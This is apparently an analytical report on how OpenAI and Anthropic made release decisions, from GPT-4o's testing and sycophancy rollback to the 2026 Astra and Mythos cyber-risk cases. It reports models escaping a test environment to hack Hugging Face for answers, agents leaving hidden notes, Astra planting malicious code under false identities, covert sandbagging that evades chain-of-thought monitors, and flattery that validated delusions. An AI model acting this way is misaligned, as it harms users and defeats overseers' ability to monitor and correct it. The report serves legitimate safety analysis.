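GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, then five months old. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the new tests for catastrophic risk to meet a May launch date set by company leaders. Citing three anonymous sources, the Post said that OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the tests began, and that testers squeezed the work into one week despite complaints. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

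OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A representative of the preparedness team confirmed that the tests took a single week but said this was enough. The team had rehearsed and had evaluators ready in several cities. It had also agreed with company leaders in April that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The representative still called the timing "squeezed," and OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

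The fallback plan was sensible, but it also protected the launch date, because a bad result would have changed only which version OpenAI launched. The plan would have failed if both versions had the same fault.

Employees expected GPT-4o to pass the tests, and it did. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) rated it low in three of the four risk categories and borderline medium in the fourth, persuasion, and the framework allowed release at medium or below. OpenAI published the card on August 8, twelve weeks after the launch. According to the card, outside red teamers (people who probe a model for faults) worked from early March until late June, about six weeks past the launch. The late testing is less worrying than it sounds because the last phase tested a voice mode, and OpenAI said it had initially held back some multimedia features for further safety work.

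Several lawsuits make much stronger claims than the Post did. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, moved up the deadline to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible," as the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for the family, alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in the year but chose May 13 to launch one day before a Google event, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming.

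The family's lawyers attribute the one-week figure to press reports, but they give no source for the claim that Altman overruled his staff. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) also makes that claim, as does Florida's attorney general in a suit covered in Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, but repeating the allegation does not add evidence for it.

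The Raine complaint has a better point about how OpenAI tested the model. It cites the system card for GPT-5, GPT-4o's successor, which reports that in tests about instructions for self-harm, GPT-4o scored 100% on single questions but only 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The lawyers go too far when they infer that OpenAI had checked GPT-4o's safety almost entirely with isolated questions, since GPT-4o's own system card describes red teamers holding longer conversations with it. But those testers concentrated on the new audio features, and a few test sessions can't reproduce months of nightly use.

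The reporting on the launch supports the charge that OpenAI rushed it, but doesn't show that anyone found a serious danger in GPT-4o and that OpenAI ignored it. A second week of the same tests would probably not have exposed the harm that later made the model notorious, because they were tests for catastrophic risk.

### How users' ratings rewarded flattery

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, all focused on personality and helpfulness. The last, on April 25, 2025, made the model so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. A week later, the company published an unusually detailed post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

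To update a model, OpenAI first trains it on examples of ideal answers and then uses reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score its answers. These signals measure such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

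A example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 10% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If it counts for half, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65. The two answers tie when approval counts for a third. Above that, training pushes the model toward flattery, even though the main signal still scores the honest answer higher and nobody has told the model to flatter. OpenAI has not published the weights it used.

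A thumbs-up records how someone feels on reading an answer, and the consequences usually come later. Suppose a woman asks whether to quit her job and open a café in a town that already has six. She gets an enthusiastic answer and gives it a thumbs-up that evening, and nobody asks her to revise the rating if the café fails 18 months later.

Users also can't rate an answer lower for an error they don't recognize. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which models trained to predict human preferences sometimes rated a well-written answer that confirmed a user's misconception above a correct one. Someone with a delusion has even less reason to object when a chatbot confirms it.

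Rare harms also have little effect on average ratings. OpenAI later found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. A trial with 10,000 people would include about seven of them. Some might love the new model, but even if all seven hated it, they would be too few to affect the overall result.

Someone who has become dependent on a chatbot returns every day, so counting how often people come back doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI had some evidence of this before the April update. In the fall of 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and ran a monthlong study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use chatbots more, so the finding doesn't prove that heavy use caused these outcomes, but it shows that frequent use is a poor measure of well-being.

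User preferences had shaped GPT-4o well before OpenAI added the thumbs signal. In passages quoted by the blogger ziyunli, the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions trained heavily this way did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users liked the model, so engineers kept relying on the method for later updates. They did so although some employees had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

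### The decision to launch the April update

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation republished by the Khaleej Times, gives the fullest account of the internal discussions, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It describes how engineers built many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, in which some users get a new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

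OpenAI agreed in its post-mortem that the test results looked good. The offline tests, which staff run without live users, showed no cause for concern, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the model.

The doubts came from employees who had spent time talking to the model, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check." These testers are experienced model designers who know the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. According to the post-mortem, some said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

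The two accounts differ on how clearly sycophancy was identified before the launch. OpenAI wrote that it "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, although employees had been discussing the risk for some time. The accounts could both be true if the channel discussed sycophancy only in general, or if its members never formally objected to HH on those grounds. But if they identified sycophancy as HH's fault before the launch, the post-mortem misdescribes a clear warning as a vague feeling.

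OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could have settled the question. Its launch-blocking tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. It was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but this work was not yet part of the release process. The Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy, but OpenAI had no way to check whether a new version followed it. Such a test was technically possible, since Anthropic had built one in 2022 and Georgetown Law lists public datasets for the purpose.

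OpenAI says it considered holding the update back because of the testers' doubts alone. It decided to launch "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model," and later described this as "the wrong call." Willison (2025), in a post also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the company's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results outweigh the vibe checks.

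The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe," ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential." Other reported answers were more dangerous. In one described by Georgetown Law, a user had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT told the user it was proud of them.

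By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it made a quick patch to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The full rollback began on Monday, April 28, and took about 24 hours.

The speed of the reversal is good evidence that public use exposes faults quickly, since the public found in two days a fault that the A/B test had missed. But employees had noticed the same fault without a public release, and users experiencing delusions were unlikely to complain.

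The rollback also left some of the sycophancy in place. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which had useful gains in math, science and coding. But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. Adam Raine died on April 11, two weeks before the April update, HH, reached the public, so HH can't have contributed to his death. The post-mortem explains in detail the few days when HH was in use, but much of the reported harm involved versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI kept in use for months.

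### What OpenAI promised to change

In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also planned to let people choose among several default personalities. That would give users more control, but the people most at risk from flattery may be the ones who choose a flattering personality.

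In its post-mortem a few days later, OpenAI went further and promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It would block launches based on indirect measurements or testers' judgment, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good." It would also add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and publish the known limitations of even small updates.

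OpenAI's promise to let testers' judgment block a launch directly addresses the April failure, since testers' doubts about HH could have stopped that release. But the company didn't say how many testers must object, how serious their doubts must be, or who decides when their judgment conflicts with the metrics. A manager who wants to launch can therefore still decide that the doubts are too slight to block it.

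Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them. OpenAI did add tests for emotional reliance and mental health over the following year.

### The return of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. In October, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

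Many users hated the change. They found GPT-5 cold, and some felt that they had lost a friend. OpenAI reversed course within 24 hours and restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these customers had needed more time to move their work, especially creative work, to the new model, and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth." People also worried about that warmth. By August, OpenAI had withdrawn one version for sycophancy, acknowledged that the version it restored was also too sycophantic, and built a safer replacement.

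There was also a humane argument for bringing GPT-4o back, at least for a while, because suddenly removing a chatbot that people depend on can hurt them. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* recounts a Wall Street Journal interview with Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona who said GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. A careful company might have kept the model for existing users, with stronger safeguards and a fixed end date. But OpenAI explained its decision mainly by citing customers' preferences, and in October Altman promised to keep GPT-4o available to paying adults. In the same session, he called it a model "that some users really love" and said it was causing others harm they didn't want.

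That October, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. According to four employees, he wrote that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by year's end. In December, Altman followed with a "code red" memo that called for "better use of user signals," according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. Futurism took this to mean more engagement, even if that meant more sycophancy. The phrase could also refer to long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI had promised in April to measure.

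On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that newer models offered the warmth and creative help that users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Given ChatGPT's large audience, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. Business customers kept the model inside their custom chatbots until April 3, and it remained available to outside developers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

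The public announcement gave no safety reason for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. But according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder, OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and wanted to move users to safer models. If so, safety concerns contributed to the removal, but only after nearly everyone had stopped using the model and OpenAI had little business to lose.

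### Commercial pressure or missing measurement

OpenAI may have made these decisions because it put growth ahead of its users' safety, or because it lacked a way to measure the harm, so decent people looking at favorable numbers made a mistake. The lack of measurement explains a good deal of what happened in April 2025. The results of every formal test supported release, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days of seeing how it behaved in public. Nothing in the company's account suggests that it faced a deadline. It had expected the update to be fairly subtle and had not planned to announce it, so waiting a week to investigate the testers' doubts would probably have caused very little difficulty.

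But a company chooses what to measure. In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. More than two years later, its release process had no test for sycophancy. This is partly because counting visits is much easier than measuring psychological harm. But Anthropic had tested for sycophancy earlier, which suggests that priorities also played a part. Commercial pressure can therefore affect releases by influencing which tests a company runs, even if no executive overrules a safety finding.

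In August, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back because customers asked for it. That decision is harder to blame on missing measurement. OpenAI still had no precise measure of how many people GPT-4o harmed, but it had a safer model in use and good reason to distrust the old one. The May 2024 launch is an intermediate case. The launch date clearly limited testing time, but the available evidence doesn't show that more time would have changed the result.

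The three decisions suggest that commercial pressure was the deeper cause, and that it did harm in April mainly through gaps in measurement. Internal records could show this to be wrong.

| Record | Would support missing measurement | Would support commercial pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals for a sycophancy test before April 2025 | Staff were building one as fast as they could | Managers refused or postponed it to avoid slowing launches |
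| Messages about whether to approve HH | Managers thought the testers' doubts were about tone | Managers knew the doubts were about sycophancy and chose the higher return rate |
| Sycophancy scores for the GPT-4o versions restored in April and August | OpenAI had no scores, or good ones | The scores were bad and OpenAI restored the model anyway |
| Later updates that users liked but behavior tests failed | OpenAI held them back | OpenAI launched them |

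OpenAI now has the sycophancy tests it lacked, so its decisions on later updates would be the best evidence of whether the missing test was the main problem. Holding back a popular update because of a bad sycophancy score would show that it was. The lack of such a case would prove little by itself, since perhaps no popular update has failed the tests.

Some of these records may become public through the courts. New York's attorney general reportedly served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states on June 12, 2026 (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). In October, eight states reportedly filed suits alleging that OpenAI deliberately tried to increase engagement and build dependency, citing the sycophancy of some of its models as evidence (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). To prove intent, the states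 will need evidence of what managers knew when they approved each version, and the messages about HH are an obvious source.

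## Astra and Mythos in 2026: releases delayed or restricted over cyber risk

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had strong evidence before a public launch that a new model could break into well-defended software. Hacking ability is easier to measure than the flattery that made GPT-4o notorious, which OpenAI had no test for in 2025. In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations. Nine weeks later, it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards. In August, OpenAI delayed parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra. It released the model 27 days after its first public warning.

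### From the Hugging Face incident to Astra's release

Astra's delay followed an accident that involved other models, not Astra. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI models got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident on July 21. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, and OpenAI had weakened their refusals for the test.

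OpenAI later said the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the incident. The danger arose during testing, before release was being considered. The incident also exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring, which had focused on the work the company considered riskiest. Fortune reported that AI agents had left each other notes on a message board for months without employees knowing.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training, while it secured its research systems. It has not published the exact dates. On August 18, OpenAI attributed the pause to both the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra, but on September 1 it cited only the incident. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company stressed that its new measures were part of a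 broader tightening of standards. The pause is therefore weak evidence that the capability threshold works, since OpenAI might have paused without a threshold.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. It paused the activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

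By August 18, the two-week pause had ended, but many Astra and cyber workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on August 28. OpenAI later said the larger runs it held back longest were for future versions of Astra. The delay therefore slowed the company's next models more than the one it was about to launch. Other research and product work continued throughout, and eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* called the pause "narrower than the word implies."

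OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and released Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first warning. It had not announced a launch date, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time was a delay. If OpenAI had planned to launch in mid-August, the rating delayed Astra by about three weeks, but if it had always planned to launch in early September, the delay was very short. OpenAI had also promised to let government agencies test the model, and the federal framework allows up to 30 days for such a review, so some of the wait might have happened even without the Critical rating.

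### The evidence for the Critical rating

OpenAI's most direct evidence, described in Astra's system card, came from its own security experts, who tested the model on real software in a laboratory. Astra received a goal, the target's source code and ordinary research tools, and it could divide the work among up to 64 additional agents. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research.

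Astra took 29 hours to find unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and combine them into an attack that ran commands on the computer running it. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's security features. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took 12 hours to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

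Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench may be too high, because the model had probably seen some of the flaws during training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and also discovered two flaws that nobody had reported.

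The security firm Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successful attacks affected browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One of them let a stranger read and change any data in a widely used database system. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

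One of the two tests for a Critical rating requires attacks on "many" hardened systems. OpenAI's system card describes successful attacks on two, and Irregular saw none. To stay below the threshold, OpenAI could have cited Irregular's result and argued that two systems are not many. It chose the stricter rating despite the stronger requirements and bad publicity just before a launch. That choice is better evidence that the threshold works than the pause is.

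### Safeguards against hackers and against the model

OpenAI had to guard against people who would use Astra for attacks and against Astra attacking something without permission.

To address the first danger, OpenAI trained the model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI had AI attackers write the prompts to defeat earlier models. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so Astra had not simply memorized how to refuse them. The test covered only the model's own refusals. In public use, classifiers also check requests and answers, and OpenAI can restrict or ban suspicious accounts.

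Four private companies then attacked the model and its safeguards together. Unlike ordinary attackers, they could see which layer had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which were that it get past the rules and leave the model capable enough to be useful. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacks, and the company added protections against them.

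Restricted access probably did more to limit misuse. In tests of legitimate security work, the public version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a working demonstration of an attack. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access level for verified defenders, it completed 92%. Advanced access was limited at launch, so the model the public got in September had almost none of this ability.

To guard against unauthorized actions by the model itself, OpenAI trained Astra to respect limits and expanded its monitoring. It estimated on August 18 that monitoring its internal training and testing added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Unlike a delay, this extra demand for computing power lasts as long as the monitoring does.

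OpenAI tested the training with a trap modeled on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks and placed a vulnerable system nearby that contained an answer but was off limits to attack. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol launched a substantial attack on the trap in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did.

Britain's AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result when it simulated hard hacking challenges in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by mistake. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. In some cases, it created false identities and made useful contributions to an open-source project so that the maintainers would later accept malicious code. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access,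 Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

The institute's simulation resembles what went wrong in July more closely than OpenAI's trap does, because the model could reach targets outside the test. But Astra often suspected that the environment was a simulation, and the institute doesn't know how much that explains Astra's behavior. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a similar problem. In about half of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

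### Releasing a model that was harder to monitor

OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. Astra's chain of thought revealed less about misbehavior than its predecessor's, and Astra could control it more. When researchers told models to reason in a particular style, such as alternating capital and small letters, Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. The AI Security Institute also found that Astra could do far more than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing down any reasoning. Astra solved competition mathematics problems of about 31 minutes' difficulty half the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached that success rate on problems of under four minutes' difficulty.

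Such abilities could help a model hide what it is doing. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate failures, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

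OpenAI gave several reasons for releasing Astra anyway. Most of the evasion happened because testers had asked for it, and Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI regards a model's alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. Monitors did much better when they checked actions as well as reasoning, and in one test they caught every attack on the planted trap. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

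These are good reasons, but they depend on alignment tests that are harder to trust when a model reveals less of its reasoning. One of OpenAI's main findings was that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated coding work. OpenAI identified that misconduct by judging the models' chains of thought, so if Astra's reasoning leaves more out, some of the improvement might come from missing evidence. The result from the planted trap is stronger because it is based on what the models did. Some of the evasion also happened without a request. In one experiment, researchers told Astra to attack the trap and mentioned that a monitor would read its reasoning, and Astra then wrote much less of it.

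OpenAI promises not to accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit", which it hasn't published, unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment. Its framework has a detailed threshold for hacking ability, which forced a public decision in August, but nothing comparable for a model that becomes harder to monitor. The decline in monitorability was therefore one consideration among many, and better results elsewhere could outweigh it.

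### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic had faced a similar decision with Claude Mythos Preview. On April 7, it published the model's system card but did not release the model to the public. It attributed the decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities" and said it would use the model in a defensive program with a limited set of partners. The program, Project Glasswing, gave companies and software maintainers a chance to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

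Outside commentators largely supported the restriction. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, wrote that limiting it to security researchers "sounds necessary to me." Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Claude Mythos*, compared the decision with OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 in 2019, which was based on a general fear of what the model might do. He argued that the danger from Mythos Preview was specific, and that selling access to anyone with a credit card would have caused chaos.

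Project Glasswing began with roughly 50 partners. By June 2, they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By then, defenders were finding flaws faster than they could verify, report and repair them, which is a good reason to give them a head start of months instead of days.

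Anthropic said in the system card that its decision to restrict the model did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which did not require the restriction. It is fair to criticize the policy for failing to identify the most obvious danger of the most capable model Anthropic had built, and also to credit the company for acting responsibly without a rule to force it. But a voluntary restriction gives the public less assurance about the next model, because the company can decide differently.

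The restriction also dealt with only part of the risk. Anthropic used Mythos Preview heavily internally for coding and other work, often with considerable autonomy. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day as the system card, put the risk that the model would cause serious harm through its own actions at "very low, but higher than for previous models." Anthropic also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these were dangerous with Mythos Preview, but wrote that the same standard of rigor "would be insufficient for more capable future models."

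### How Mythos-class models reached the public

On June 2, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that it had "yet to develop." On June 9, it released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, and said its safeguards were now robust enough.

A week is a very short time to solve a problem that no developer was known to have solved. Most likely, the safeguards were nearly finished on June 2, and Anthropic had been describing a higher standard than it went on to use. It had said that good safeguards must be both strong and precise, and it admitted that Fable 5's were broader than it wanted. Still, anyone who relied on the June 2 statement would have expected a longer wait. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the release also came just over a week after Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock listing.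 Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic product executive, told Nolan that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails." Nothing published shows that the listing influenced the date.

The safeguards used a classifier to detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When it detected one, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company accepted many false alarms to release the new model sooner, and for the time being it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, including harmless ones.

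Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, one that works on many requests, and found none. Another outside partner tried single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak methods, and the model complied with none of them. But Britain's AI Security Institute made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic doubted that anyone could prevent such jailbreaks entirely, so it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch them before people used them on a large scale.

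Project Glasswing's partners received Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 but without the cyber safeguards. Three days after the launch, US export controls interrupted both releases. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the controls barred only foreign nationals, but the company could not immediately check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

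Anthropic has kept the two-part arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the public can use Fable 5.2, while approved cyberdefenders and life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI released Astra in much the same way. Both companies concluded that they could sell a model widely if they reserved its most dangerous abilities for people they had vetted.

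### Anthropic's unreleased Model 2

In August 2026, Anthropic revealed in a risk report that it was using an unreleased model, which it called Model 2. The available evidence doesn't establish that Anthropic withheld Model 2 because it was too dangerous, although some accounts treat it as another Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did withhold for that reason.

Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). Employees used Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding and producing data. Anthropic saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though a smaller one than between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. According to the report, the company had no current plans to release the model, which doesn't rule out a later release.

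In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low," which makes the confusion understandable, but the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Developers can have many ordinary reasons not to sell an experimental model, such as the cost of running it or a better version already in training. Anthropic's internal records might show that safety played a part, but Model 2 shouldn't count as an example of restraint until such evidence appears.

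Model 2 matters more as an example of internal use. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of the model than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests could no longer measure improvements in ability. Keeping a misaligned model off the market does not prevent it from sabotaging research or writing hidden flaws into a company's code.

### A working threshold or a brief concession

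Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the company's pause a positive sign and a possible guide for future cases, Axios reported. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. He also argued that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. If Freedman is right, fear of losing researchers can make a company more cautious about releasing models, despite its fear of losing customers if it waits.

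Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, doubted that delaying Astra would change much. He said that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause" and wants governments to stop the creation of superhuman autonomous systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

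For people who accept that companies will keep building such models, the 27 days show that the threshold worked well as an alarm. OpenAI acted before it had finished measuring Astra and applied the stricter rating even though the evidence left some room for argument. It also slowed its research and kept Astra's most dangerous cyber abilities from the general public. Without the threshold, OpenAI might have taken some of these steps because of the Hugging Face incident, but it would have had less reason to announce them or to tie them to Astra.

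It is much less clear that the threshold could have stopped the release. OpenAI's framework sets no general standard for sufficient safeguards, so nobody outside the company knows whether OpenAI would have withheld Astra if it had refused 80% of the jailbreaks instead of 91.5%. OpenAI announced the Critical rating and its confidence in the safeguards in the same post, two days before the launch. In November, it released two more models rated Critical. The rating now mainly requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards working and improve them as its models become more capable.

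The short interval doesn't prove that OpenAI rushed. It had strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February and had been securing its research systems since July, which means much of the work was under way before August 7. Anthropic took 63 days to get from Mythos Preview to Fable 5, but it started with a finished model and no safeguards it considered adequate for the public. Fable 5 had also been back on sale for two months by September, so Astra added less to the abilities already available than Mythos Preview would have in April.

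The outside testers' schedule is a better reason for concern. Apollo had three days with a nearly final version of Astra. The AI Security Institute said that limited time had made its work on monitorability less thorough, and it could not finish testing how well monitors would catch Astra during long tasks with tools. OpenAI considered the decline in monitorability serious. Another week or two might have let the institute finish those tests before OpenAI released the model to the public.

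## What safety documents cover and how reliable they are

A company can use a safety document to decide whether to release a model or to justify that decision afterward, and outsiders can use it to check the decision. It can inform the decision only if the people deciding see it first. Outsiders can check it only if it describes methods and failures in enough detail for them to challenge its conclusions. OpenAI published Astra's system card on launch day, too late for outsiders to influence the release, so its value to them depends mainly on how much they can check.

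### What the documents cover

The table compares the main tests in documents from five developers. Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta have released newer models since the 2025 documents listed here, so their rows may not reflect current practice.

| Developer and document | Dangerous abilities tested | Tests for misalignment | Protection against misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra system card, September 2026 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Breaking limits, sabotage, deliberate underperformance, hiding reasoning | Tests of jailbreaks and hidden instructions, classifiers, monitoring, restricted access |
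| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 system cards, February and May 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Tests of harmful requests, malicious use of coding agents and hidden instructions |
| Google DeepMind: Gemini 3 Pro model card and safety report, November 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation | Whether the model can recognize its situation and evade oversight | Automated safety tests and human red teaming |
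| xAI: Grok 4 model card, August 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | Dishonesty | Tests of harmful requests and hijacked agents, filters for biological and chemical weapons |
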